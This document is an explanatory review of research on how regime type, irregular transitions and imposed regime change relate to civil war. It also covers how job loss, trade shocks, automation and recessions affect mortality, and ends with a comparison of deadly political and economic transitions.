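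The researchers measured each country's government with the Polity index, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy. Each time a civil war began, they compared the country where it started with the countries then at peace. They also recorded how recently each country's political system had changed, and assumed that the effect of a change faded with time. They found that intermediate regimes had the most civil wars, even when they had had time to settle after a change. A recent change separately raised the risk, whether it was towards democracy or away from it.

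The usual explanation is that people in an intermediate regime are free enough to organise, but the government doesn't meet their demands and is too weak to suppress them. A dictatorship can prevent rebellion by force, while a democracy lets the government's opponents win power peacefully. The risk of civil war therefore rises and then falls as countries become more democratic.

Gleditsch and Ruggeri, in *Political opportunity structures, democracy, and civil war* (2010), estimated the same curve for 1946 to 2004. Their dataset has a row for each country in each year, and it counts any new conflict between a government and rebels that killed at least 25 people in a year. Their first model adjusts for income, population and earlier conflict. In that model, a country's Polity score changes the logarithm of its odds of conflict by approximately:

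−0.0101 × (Polity score)²

This adds nothing at a score of 0 and subtracts 1.01 at either −10 or +10, which divides the odds by about 2.7. The odds of a new conflict were therefore about 2.7 times as high in a country in the middle of the scale as in an otherwise similar country at either end.

Some datasets do not show this curve. Brookings' *Democracy and civil war* (2017) notes that Nicholas Sambanis compared several lists of civil wars and found that intermediate government and political instability were linked to war only after 1945. Other researchers found no reliable link between the type of government and civil war.

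### A measure that partly counts violence

A more serious problem is that the Polity index may place a country in the middle of the scale because the country is already violent. Two of the index's components concern political participation, and they allow coders to class a country's politics as "factional", which moves it towards the middle. The coding manual describes factional politics as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" competition that may extend to civil war. When Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, removed these components from the index, the link between intermediate regimes and civil war disappeared.

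Gleditsch and Ruggeri describe another flaw of the same kind. Polity gives a special code to countries where central authority has completely collapsed, often because of fighting, and recommends replacing that code with a score of 0, the middle of the scale. Gleditsch and Ruggeri instead gave these countries the most autocratic score and marked them separately. Their odds of a new conflict were about 18 times those of an otherwise similar autocracy, so counting them as half-democratic would badly distort the results.

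The curve remained after this correction. Gleditsch and Ruggeri then marked the ratings Vreeland had objected to and allowed for recent irregular changes of leader, such as coups. The curve became flatter and its peak moved towards autocracy. That model's coefficients imply that the odds of conflict for the riskiest governments were about 1.5 times those for a full autocracy and about three times those for a full democracy. They prefer a simpler model in which the risk falls steadily as democracy increases, by about 60% from full autocracy to full democracy, but the statistical case for it is modest. The results only partly supported Vreeland's criticism, because one suspect component was linked to more conflict, as he expected, but the other was linked to less.

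A newer dataset avoids some of these problems. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, usually asks five experts on a country to rate separate features of its politics, such as freedom of speech or vote buying. In *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* (2016), Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues used V-Dem data for 1946 to 2010 and found the upside-down U again. Partial freedom of speech and association accounted for the curve, and V-Dem rates both without considering violence. But cleaner elections went with a lower risk of war at nearly every level. Among the detailed ratings of elections, only the two that measure violence and intimidation produced the curve, as Vreeland's criticism would predict.

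Vreeland was therefore right that the original measure exaggerated the pattern, but the pattern does not seem to be entirely an artefact. The evidence that established democracies are safer is stronger, and Hegre (2014) reviewed the research in *Democracy and Armed Conflict* and concluded that this finding largely holds up. Researchers have not yet settled whether a half-democratic government is more dangerous than a stable dictatorship.

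### Large changes, and leaders who arrive by force

Many intermediate regimes are in transition, so the danger may come from the change itself. Regan and Bell (2010), in *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle*, examined how countries had become intermediate regimes. Civil war was most likely in the first few years after the change. The risk was higher if the country had previously been a democracy, and it rose with the size of the change. Hegre and colleagues found that intermediate regimes remained dangerous even after they had settled. Both findings can be true if the risk starts very high and then falls to a level still above that of other governments.

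The Polity index misses some of the most important regime changes. The Cuban and Iranian revolutions barely altered either country's score, because each replaced one undemocratic government with another. Gleditsch and Ruggeri therefore looked at how leaders gained and lost power. They counted a transition as irregular if a leader lost office in violation of the prevailing rules and a new leader took power, also in violation of the rules, within twelve months. They excluded transitions that came after fighting had begun.

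| Type of year | Country-years | New conflicts | Share with a new conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular transition | 253 | 30 | 12% |
| No irregular transition | 6,818 | 250 | 4% |
| Change from democracy to autocracy | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| Change from autocracy to democracy | 87 | 5 | 6% |

The last two rows use Polity scores, so they overlap with the first two. As in Regan and Bell, losing democracy appears more dangerous than gaining it, but the two rows contain only 11 conflicts in total. Two more conflicts after moves to democracy would have raised the share of those moves followed by conflict from 6% to 8%.

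Gleditsch and Ruggeri found that an irregular transition roughly doubled the odds of a new conflict, even after they controlled for income, population, the level of democracy and earlier conflict. A leader who had taken power irregularly faced almost three times the usual risk at first. The difference then shrank, and after about five and a half years it was no longer statistically clear. In Ethiopia, for example, army officers overthrew the emperor in 1974 and killed two of their own heads of state in the struggle that followed. Several existing rebel groups then stepped up their attacks, and by 1976 the country was at war.

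A coup and a rebellion can also have a common cause, such as a collapsing economy. The researchers partly dealt with this by estimating each country's risk of an irregular transition from its economy, religion, region and recent politics. Countries with a higher estimated risk had more conflicts, whether or not a transition took place. This fits the idea that rebels attack when a government looks weak, but the same troubles could have caused both the weakness and the revolt.

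In the model, a recent conflict affected the odds of a new one far more than a change of leader did. A country that had just ended a conflict had nearly eight times the odds of a similar country that had been at peace for decades. Income had a smaller effect, and a country ten times richer than another had about half the odds.

### What protects a country during a change

Democracy seems to protect rich countries from armed conflict better than poor ones. Hegre (2003), in *Disentangling Democracy and Development as Determinants of Armed Conflict*, counted 30 armed conflicts in democracies between 1960 and 2000. Only three, including the one in Northern Ireland, were in countries with above-average income for a democracy, and 21 were in the poorest quarter. Among autocracies, 13 of 43 conflicts were in the poorest quarter, so poverty mattered less there. Hegre found strong evidence that democracy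 is associated with peace only where incomes or literacy are high. The proposed reason is that poor democracies often break down, and groups that expect this have less reason to accept losing an election.

Elections alone are not enough to reduce the risk of civil war. *Which institutions matter?* (Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård, 2020) separated the limits that voters place on leaders from those that parliaments and courts impose. Each kind was associated with a lower risk, but the association was clear only in countries that had both. Freer elections did not reduce the risk where parliament was weak and the courts were not independent. In such a country, a losing group has no protection from the winners until the next vote, and it may doubt that there will be one. Sunni Arabs in Iraq were in that position in 2005.

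Research in the 2020s has paid more attention to democracies in decline. In *When Autocratisation Turns Violent*, Mross, Nowack and Fiedler studied moves away from democracy around the world between 1945 and 2023. They proposed that war can begin because people resist a leader's seizure of power, or because leaders use violence to strengthen their hold on power. ECPR, the academic association that hosted the paper, reports that the risk was highest where such a move coincided with an economic downturn or deep social divisions. The result is provisional because this is a conference paper, but it suggests that political change and economic trouble are more dangerous together.

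Most periods of political change also end without a new regime. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues identified 680 periods between 1900 and 2019 when a country became substantially more or less democratic. Only 32% ended in a transition between democracy and autocracy. Some of the others could not have, such as those in which a democracy became more democratic, but many moved towards a transition and then stalled or reversed. Researchers who study only completed transitions may mistake the causes of a transition for the causes of the violence around it.

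In a doctoral dissertation, Frank (2026) treats civil war as the later stage of a process that begins with protests or the formation of rebel groups. Frank found that the country-level conditions researchers usually associate with civil war predict collective action in general, which suggests they are better at identifying countries where people will mobilise than at predicting which of those movements will turn into wars.

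### Relative and absolute risk

An irregular transition can triple the risk of war and still be followed by peace nearly every time. Gleditsch and Ruggeri's counts give the following figures:

risk with an irregular transition = 30 ÷ 253 = 11.9%

risk without one = 250 ÷ 6,818 = 3.7%

relative risk = 11.9 ÷ 3.7 = 3.2

absolute difference = 11.9 − 3.7 = 8.2 percentage points

In absolute terms, the relative risk of 3.2 means about one extra conflict for every twelve irregular transitions. No new conflict began in 223 of the 253 irregular transitions, or 88%. Of the 280 conflicts in the data, 250 began in years without an irregular transition.

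Part of that difference reflects the kinds of countries that have coups. After adjustment for income, population and the other controls, an irregular transition multiplied the odds of conflict by about 2.2. The added risk depends on the starting risk. In this table, the middle row starts from the actual average for years without an irregular transition, and the other two starting risks are invented.

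| Country | Yearly risk without a transition | Risk with one | Transitions per extra conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very stable | 0.2% | 0.4% | About 420 |
| Average | 3.7% | 7.8% | About 24 |
| Very unstable | 15% | 28% | About 8 |

The same multiplier adds a quarter of a percentage point in the first country and 13 points in the third. The multiplier alone is therefore a poor guide to how worried people in a particular country should be. The average also includes rebellions with as few as 25 deaths a year, so in most countries the risk of a war on Iraq's scale is much lower than these figures.

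More than 40% of states that have regime change imposed from outside have a civil war within the next ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*. That figure is less striking than it first appears beside the 12%, because risk also grows with the length of time counted. A country with an ordinary risk of 3.7% a year would have a 31% chance of at least one new conflict in ten years. The comparison is rough because the two figures may define war differently, and because the same few countries have repeated conflicts while many have none.

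Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, collected every case of imposed regime change from the past two centuries and concluded that it makes civil war more likely. The Cato Institute's *Catastrophic Success* summarises two reasons. The defeated country's army disintegrates, leaving armed men without jobs or commanders, and the new government has to please a foreign power as well as its own people. Both happened in Iraq, where the occupiers dissolved what remained of the army by decree. But foreign powers tend to overthrow governments in countries that are already at war or badly divided, and many of them would have had a high risk of civil war anyway.

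## Job loss in rich democracies: when it kills and when it does not

Since the 1970s, millions of people in rich democracies have lost their jobs to recessions, imports and machines while their governments stayed in place. The effects of job loss are therefore easier to see in these countries than in Russia or Iraq, where the state also collapsed. Men who lose long-held jobs die at higher rates for decades, and death rates also rise in places that lose their factories. Yet death rates tend to be lower than usual in recessions, when unemployment is high.

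### Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania

Unemployed people die at higher rates than people with jobs, but this is weak evidence that job loss raises the risk of death, because illness can also cause job loss. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) reduced this problem by studying mass layoffs, which depend on how a firm is doing rather than on any one worker's health.

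They used Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records to find men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30% below its earlier peak. They then looked for 21,573 men, about a third of them displaced, in federal death records up to 2006. Their model was:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = δ × *D* + effects of age, year and earlier earnings

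Here *p* is a man's probability of dying in a given year, *D* is 1 after displacement and 0 otherwise, and δ is the effect of displacement. Over the whole period δ averaged 0.17, which raises the odds of dying by about 19%. It was 0.69 two to three years after the layoff, which doubles the odds, and still 0.13 after 16 years or more, which raises them by about 14%.

Displaced men's death rate was an estimated 50 to 100% above normal just after the layoff, and 10 to 15% above normal 20 years later. If the later increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. The absolute risk in any one year was small. Between 1987 and 1993, 5.2 of every thousand displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every thousand other men.

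Firms might still have dismissed their least healthy workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including the men who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. The results were less precise but of similar size. Most of the firms also had unions or followed seniority rules, which limited managers' choice of whom to dismiss. A man who happened to die during a layoff year would look like someone who had lost his job, so the researchers left out all deaths in that year, which probably made their estimate too low.

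Lower pay may explain much of the long-run effect. Displaced men earned about 40% less than expected in the first year and were still earning about 15% less after 11 years. Among all the men in the study, those who had earned 10% less in the 1970s had death rates about 5% higher. At that rate, a lasting pay cut of 15 to 20% would raise the death rate by 7.5 to 10%, which is more than half of the long-run increase. Mortality also rose more in groups of workers whose industry or employer size made larger pay cuts likely. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because depression after a layoff could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life.

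Men who lost their jobs after 60 had almost no long-run increase in mortality. They had fewer years of pay to lose, and many could soon draw a pension and join Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The study could not measure the effect of losing health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer. It included no women, because too few had held such stable jobs in the 1970s. Pennsylvania had an unusually severe recession in the early 1980s, so the average American layoff may do less harm than those in the study.

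### Layoffs outside the United States

European workers usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job, and many lose less income than American workers do. The first European studies had mixed results. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study in which men died at higher rates for up to four years after their workplace closed, a Norwegian study that found a somewhat higher risk of death after plants cut staff, and a Finnish study that found no effect.

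Later research points more clearly towards harm. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) lists studies from Denmark, the Netherlands and Brazil in which men who lost their jobs in closures or mass layoffs had higher mortality. Two of the Danish study's researchers had earlier found no effect of displacement on stress-related illness there. Denmark and the Netherlands have universal health insurance and generous unemployment benefits, which may reduce these deaths but do not seem to prevent all of them.

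### Places that lost their factories

A layoff can also harm people who never worked at the firm, such as shopkeepers and workers' relatives. Researchers include these people by comparing whole areas.

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi studied the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which came into force in January 1994 and gradually removed American tariffs on Mexican goods. They calculated how exposed each area was by adding up, across its industries:

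share of local jobs × Mexico's strength as an exporter × American tariff before NAFTA

An area was highly exposed if many of its people made goods that tariffs had protected and that Mexico exported successfully. The study covered 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market, from 1986 to 2008. Before 1994, death rates followed the same trend in more and less exposed areas. Afterwards, they rose gradually in the more exposed areas as employment fell.

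In an area with average exposure, NAFTA raised the yearly death rate by 0.68% over 15 years, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1%. If the same increase applied to the whole country, it would mean about 16,000 more deaths a year. This national figure is rough, because comparing areas cannot detect effects they all shared, such as cheaper goods. The percentage increase was tiny compared with Russia's in the early 1990s.

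Men aged 25 to 44 in 1994 had the largest increase in death rate. Their rate rose 8.9% more in the most exposed quarter of areas than in the least exposed quarter. But people who were 65 or over that year made up about half of the extra deaths, because far more of them die in any year. Three quarters of the extra deaths in this older group were among women, mostly widows. The researchers suspect that children and grandchildren who had lost work could no longer help them with money. In a national survey, widows received about twice as much from younger relatives as married women of the same age. This evidence is only suggestive, but it implies that a study of laid-off workers alone could miss most of the deaths.

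The agreement between the NAFTA and Pennsylvania studies is also weaker evidence than it appears. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi calculate that the NAFTA deaths imply a 15% rise in mortality for each worker who lost a job, close to Sullivan and von Wachter's estimate for Pennsylvania. That calculation is valid only if nearly all the extra deaths were among displaced workers, and the NAFTA study's results by age show that this was not the case.

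### Chinese imports, robots and car plants

Congress made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent in 2000, which ended the risk of a sudden tariff increase, and imports then grew quickly. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2020) found that fatal drug overdoses rose more in counties whose industries the change had exposed to greater competition. The increase was specifically among white people, and it remained after the researchers allowed for state laws on health care and the availability of opioids. In an earlier version, Pierce and Schott (2016) also reported more suicides but fewer fatal heart attacks in these counties.

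Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi estimated that when Chinese imports reduced the share of people with jobs by one percentage point, the death rate from all causes rose by about 1.5%. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from just above zero to about 3%.

Industrial robots had a similar effect on middle-aged people. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) covers 1993 to 2007. Areas already in trouble might have bought more robots, so the researchers predicted each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers, roughly the national increase over the period, led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, an increase of 1 to 2%, and nearly four more per 100,000 women.

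A car plant's closure is more sudden than the spread of robots or imports. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, compared 29 manufacturing counties near plants that closed between 2002 and 2009 with 83 near plants that stayed open. Overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the closures. Five years after the closures, the counties near closed plants had 8.6 more opioid overdose deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than expected from the trend in the other counties (95% interval 2.6 to 14.6), an increase of about 85% on an expected rate of roughly ten. Young white men had the largest increase, about 20 deaths per 100,000.

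The closures happened in only ten commuting zones, so one or two unusual places could have influenced the result. But the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant in nearby counties with little manufacturing, as expected if the closures themselves were responsible.

Local conditions also seem to have affected how many people died. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots led to more suicides and overdose deaths among middle-aged men in states with less generous Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and unemployment benefits. The effects were also larger in states with low minimum wages, and overdose deaths may have risen more where doctors prescribed more opioids. This is more direct evidence for London's argument about income support than East Germany provides, because it compares places that faced the same kind of shock. But it does not prove that the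 benefits saved lives, because states with generous benefits also differ from the rest in education, incomes and politics, and robots were not spread evenly among them. Venkataramani and colleagues studied too few closures to test whether such differences mattered.

### Recessions in which fewer people died

American life expectancy rose during most of the Great Depression, even though unemployment peaked at about a quarter of the workforce. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) reports an increase from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 within four years. Life expectancy rose for both men and women, and for both white and non-white Americans.

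The choice of starting year exaggerates the gain, because an influenza epidemic raised deaths in the winter of 1928–29. Measured from 1927, when life expectancy was 60.4 years, the increase was about three years. Deaths from infectious disease were also falling for reasons unrelated to the economy. David Stuckler and colleagues used bank failures to measure how badly the Depression hit each American city. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, mortality fell in the cities, but bank failures were associated with only two changes: more suicides and fewer road deaths. The Depression clearly did not cause a general mortality crisis, but it may not have saved many lives either.

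Evidence from the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 is better because researchers can compare hundreds of areas before and after it. *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found that an area's age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5% for each percentage point rise in its unemployment rate. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate, or more than 50,000 fewer deaths a year. The effect lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are less precise. It was equivalent to an extra year of life for one in 25 people aged 55.

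Of the more than 300 experts the researchers surveyed, half had expected the recession to raise mortality and only 27% had expected it to lower mortality. Migration does not explain the fall. Unrecorded departures from the worst-hit areas could have made death rates there look too low, but the researchers got similar results when they followed older people based on where they had lived before the recession. Their method cannot detect harm that affected the whole country equally, such as stress from the stock market crash.

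Other rich countries show a similar pattern, though less clearly among older people. Dadgar and Norström (2021), in *Is there a link between all-cause mortality and economic fluctuations?*, examined 21 countries from 1960 to 2018. Rising unemployment was associated with lower mortality among infants and people aged 20 to 64, but not clearly among people over 65. In the American study, people over 65 accounted for about three quarters of the avoided deaths, so whatever prevented deaths among older Americans may not have done so in every country.

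The severity of a recession may matter too. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research on nearly three dozen countries over 200 years, which found that small recessions went with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality. They found no such shift in their own data as the local shock grew, but no American area went through anything like Russia's collapse.

### Suicide

Suicide was an exception in the Depression. *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?* reports that suicides in the United States rose by 22.8% between 1928 and 1932. They accounted for less than 2% of all deaths, so this increase had little effect on life expectancy. The same review reports that suicide rates rose by 39% in Japan, 44% in Hong Kong and 45% in South Korea during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. There was no clear increase in Taiwan and Singapore, which the crisis hit less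 severely.

Early studies linked the Great Recession to more suicides in the United States, but the review *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States* cites later work that found little evidence of a link after adjusting for earlier trends and the seasons. Suicides were already increasing before 2008, so simply comparing the years before and after would attribute to the recession deaths that were likely anyway. Finkelstein and colleagues found that suicides fell in the areas where unemployment rose most. The review also notes that welfare policy can weaken the link between recessions and suicide, which may be one reason countries differ.

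### How workers can die more while the population dies less

Few people lose a long-held job even in a bad recession, but nearly everyone breathes the local air and uses the roads. A small benefit to the whole population from cleaner air and safer roads can therefore outweigh serious harm to displaced workers.

In a hypothetical city of one million people, 9,000 die in a normal year. Then 20,000 men lose their long-held jobs in a recession, and their death rate rises by 75%. Because there is less traffic and industry, everyone else's death rate falls by 2%.

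| | Deaths in a normal year | Deaths in the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Men who lose their jobs | 80 | 140 |
| Everyone else | 8,920 | 8,742 |
| Total | 9,000 | 8,882 |

Deaths among the displaced men rise by 60, but deaths in the city as a whole fall by 118. Sullivan and von Wachter make the same point about their results. They add that studies of recessions usually count deaths in the same year, while most of the deaths they found came many years after the layoff.

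Cleaner air is the best-supported explanation for the general benefit. Finkelstein and colleagues found that pollution fell most where the Great Recession was worst, and stayed lower for as long as mortality did. They estimate that the drop in pollution explains at least 20% of the fall in mortality, and possibly all of it. Heart disease and strokes, which air pollution makes more likely, accounted for about half of the avoided deaths. The age pattern also fits, since most retired people had no job to lose and little income at risk but still benefited from the cleaner air.

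An older theory was that people live more healthily when they work less. The researchers found little evidence for this, or for the suggestions that infections spread less in a recession and that nursing homes can hire staff more easily. The range of 20% to 100% still allows for other causes. For example, deaths in motor accidents also fell, which cleaner air cannot explain.

### Which jobs disappear

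This arithmetic does not explain why imports raised mortality across whole areas, whereas the Great Recession lowered it. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi propose that the shocks differed because people lost different kinds of work. They estimated how much each shock changed the death rate per percentage-point fall in the share of people with jobs.

| Cause of the job losses | Share of losses in manufacturing | Change in the death rate |
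|---|---|---|
| Mexican imports (NAFTA) | More than 80% | Rose 1.4% |
| Chinese imports | More than 90% | Rose 1.5% |
| Great Recession | 15% | Fell 0.75% |

Three shocks are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers also compared areas within the Great Recession. Some had lost mainly factory jobs, and others mainly jobs in building, shops and services. A one-point fall in manufacturing employment raised the death rate by 1.4%, while a one-point fall in other employment lowered it by 1.1%. If *m* is the share of lost jobs that were in manufacturing, the overall effect of a one-point fall is:

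change in death rate = 1.4% × *m* − 1.1% × (1 − *m*)

For the Great Recession, with *m* at 0.15, this gives a fall of about 0.7%, very close to the actual estimate. With *m* at 0.8, as under NAFTA, it gives a rise of 0.9%. The researchers' more detailed calculation gives 1.1%, and their direct estimate is 1.4%. On these figures, job losses raise mortality when more than about 44% of them are in manufacturing. That threshold is approximate because both effects are uncertain and come from one recession in one country.

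The agreement is still impressive, since the calculation used data from the Great Recession, not from the trade shocks whose effects it predicted. The researchers do not know why factory jobs are different. They found that losses of factory jobs raised mortality whoever had held the jobs, and losses of other jobs lowered it. This counts against the explanation that manufacturing employs many men in their prime working years, who are especially vulnerable. The researchers think it more likely that factory workers lose more because their jobs are better paid, more secure and more often unionised than any they can find afterwards. That would fit the Pennsylvania results, in which larger pay cuts went with more deaths.

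Permanent job losses may be deadlier than temporary ones, but this is less certain. A typical recession reduces most people's lifetime income only slightly, while a town that loses its main industry may never recover. Dadgar and Norström's results fit this distinction: economic growth lowered mortality in the long run, even though rising unemployment went with fewer deaths in the short run. But nobody has separated the effect of permanence from that of manufacturing. Factory jobs lost in a recession often never return, so differences between sectors may partly reflect differences between permanent and temporary losses.

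### Deaths of despair: lost work or available drugs?

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s, after decades of decline. The main causes were drug overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease, which Case and Deaton later called "deaths of despair". They blamed a long decline in the lives of people without a university degree, who had lost good jobs and with them stable marriages and a place in the community. On this view, losing a way of life over a generation matters more than unemployment in any one year.

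Critics reply that overdose deaths rose because drugs became more dangerous and easier to get. The economist Christopher Ruhm compared American counties from 1999 to 2015 and found that overdose deaths rose more where the economy did badly. But economic decline explained less than a tenth of the overall rise, and perhaps none of it after allowing for other differences between counties. Venkataramani and colleagues argue that such studies find weak effects because income and unemployment rates are poor measures of a lasting loss of opportunity.

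The marketing of OxyContin, a powerful prescription opioid that went on sale in 1996, provides a cleaner test of how drug supply affected deaths. A few states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, and the manufacturer marketed OxyContin less there. Abby Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths grew much more slowly in those states over the next two decades. The states had adopted the forms years before OxyContin went on sale, so their rules were not a response to the epidemic or to later factory closures.

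The car-plant study also provides evidence that drug supply matters. In the counties where plants stayed open, opioid deaths rose from about 1 per 100,000 working-age adults in 2001 to about 12 by 2010, so most of the increase happened without a closure. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues attribute only about 12% of the rise in overdose deaths among working-age adults to automation by robots. Overdose deaths in the United States then fell by about a quarter in 2024 without a revival in factory employment.

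Drug supply therefore better explains the size of the epidemic, while economic decline helps explain where it was worst and who died. The two causes probably multiplied each other's effects, as with cheap vodka in Russia. Other rich countries also lost factories but had no overdose epidemic on the American scale. Drug supply could explain this difference, but so could public health care and better benefits, if they protected people who had lost their jobs.

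The dispute concerns only some of the deaths that follow job loss. In the areas NAFTA hit hardest, deaths rose from nearly every major cause, and deaths of despair were a very small share of all deaths. The displaced men in Pennsylvania were already dying at higher rates in the 1980s, about ten years before OxyContin went on sale.

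## What separates the deadly transitions from the others

Seven conditions recurred in the deadliest cases and were mostly absent where few people died. No single one explains the difference. The number of conditions present is also a poor guide to the death toll, because famine, civil war and deaths from drinking each depended on a different combination.

### Seven features and nine cases

| Feature | Present if |
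|---|---|
| Institutional gap | Old rules or services stopped working before replacements were running |
| Dependence on a job | People who lost their work also lost most of their income, food or medical care |
| Weak state | The government could not collect taxes, keep order or deliver services in much of the country |
| Unreliable armed men | Many soldiers, police or militiamen had lost their pay or posts, or obeyed someone other than the government |
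| Unaccountable rulers | Rulers did not learn the truth about the danger, or the people at risk had no lawful way to remove them |
| Easy supply | Alcohol, drugs or weapons became much cheaper or easier to get |
| Contested rule | Organised groups disagreed about which of them should govern |

The institutional gap measures speed relative to preparation. A ten-year reform can leave a gap if nobody builds the new courts and tax offices, while a change that takes a few months can leave none.

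In the next table, a question mark next to a rating means the evidence for it is weak, and a question mark alone means there is too little evidence for a rating.

| Case | Gap | Job | Weak state | Armed men | Rulers | Supply | Contest | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia after 1991 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly? | Partly | Yes | Partly | Millions |
| East Germany | No | No | No | No | No | No? | No | Thousands |
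| Hungary | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly? | No | Thousands |
| China, 1959–61 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Over 16 million |
| Bengal, 1943 | Partly? | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | About 2 million |
| Punjab, 1947 | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Congo, 1960–65 | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Partly? | Yes? | Yes | 100,000? |
| Iraq after 2003 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 200,000 to 500,000 |
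| American factory regions | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Thousands a year |

Several of these ratings are debatable. Russia's soldiers often went unpaid in the 1990s but mostly obeyed orders, and the separatist war in Chechnya affected only a small part of the country. Bengal had no change of regime in 1943, so its gap is the disruption of the rice trade by war and export bans. Nobody counted the weapons in Punjab, and the evidence there is more about veterans' skills than their guns.

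China has by far the highest death toll but only three clear "yes" ratings, while the Congo has four and a much lower toll. In both China and Bengal, people lost their lawful means of getting food, and the rulers who controlled the supply were misinformed or did not answer to them. China's strong government made the famine worse, because a weak one could not have collected so much grain. State capacity protects people only if the rulers know what is happening and have a reason to help.

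In Punjab, the Congo and Iraq, rival groups competed to rule, and armed men operated outside the government's control. Russia had neither problem on a national scale. Its deaths came from illness, accidents and drink, after people lost secure work and vodka became very cheap. Some American factory regions had a much milder version of the same combination, with opioids in place of vodka.

### Pairs that were alike in other ways

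Comparing cases that had a lot in common gives a better idea of which features mattered.

- Portugal left Angola and Mozambique in the same hurry, but only Angola, which had three rival armed movements, was at war on independence day.
- Soldiers in Tanganyika and the Congo mutinied over similar grievances, but few people died in Tanganyika, where hardly anyone disputed the president's right to call in foreign troops.
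- The Allies dissolved Germany's army in 1945 without provoking an insurgency, but they had millions of soldiers there to keep order, unlike the occupiers of Iraq.
- Bengal's labourers were often no poorer than its sharecroppers in normal times, but far more of them starved because they had to buy their rice.
- Guangdong exaggerated its 1958 harvest more than most Chinese provinces but cut the amount of grain it sent away, and its death rate peaked far below that of Sichuan, which went on delivering.
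- Poland and Russia lost the same share of their jobs, but men's life expectancy fell much further in Russia, where vodka was cheap and few unemployed people received help.
- Robots led to more suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men in American states with meagre benefits than in states with generous ones.

Comparisons within a single country are the most informative because the people compared shared a government and a currency. Poland and Russia differed in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap between them was due to vodka and how much to benefits. The colonial pairs are good evidence that a contest over who rules is dangerous, but they cover only the first months of independence, and Mozambique's own civil war began two years later.

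### Is speed dangerous by itself?

East Germany changed faster than any other post-communist country, and its mortality crisis was one of the shortest. Speed may have helped because West German law, money and social insurance were ready to replace the old systems, so people who lost their jobs did not have to wait years for a benefit system. Guinea became independent four days after its referendum and had no civil war. Poland freed most of its prices almost overnight in January 1990, and its death rates were soon falling.

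The economist Vladimir Popov takes the opposite view. In *Mortality and life expectancy in post-communist countries* (2018), he argues that gradual reform spreads out the stress of unemployment and migration and gives institutions a better chance of surviving. Life expectancy fell by about four years in Belarus, which reformed slowly, and by about six in Russia. But Belarus also kept a more capable state, which could explain its milder crisis. Ukraine also reformed slowly, yet it belonged to what Brainerd and Cutler call the "mortality belt" of the western Soviet Union.

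Speed is dangerous mainly when old institutions end before new ones can replace them. A slower change gives people time to build the new ones, but only helps if they use that time, and in India the parties could not agree on what to build. Once a crisis has begun, haste does more direct harm, as it did to the refugees in Punjab.

### How explanations performed across the post-communist countries

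The post-communist countries are the only group here that is large enough for statistical comparison. Scheiring, Irdam and King (2018), in *Cross-Country Evidence on the Social Determinants of the Post-Socialist Mortality Crisis*, reviewed studies of why mortality differed among them. They found 11,302 articles in their first search and eventually kept 39 that covered more than one country and tested several factors at once. They sorted the factors into 20 groups and scored each group:

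performance = tests that found a significant link ÷ all tests of that factor

Unemployment, for example, was significant in five of six tests (83%). A study that measured the same idea in several ways could count more than once.

| Factor | Significant | Not significant | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic inequality | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Social welfare | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Religious composition | 2 | 0 | 100% |
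| Democracy | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Economic performance | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| Unemployment | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Privatisation | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Alcohol consumption | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Freeing of prices and trade | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Health spending and facilities | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Drinking pattern, such as binges | 2 | 4 | 33% |

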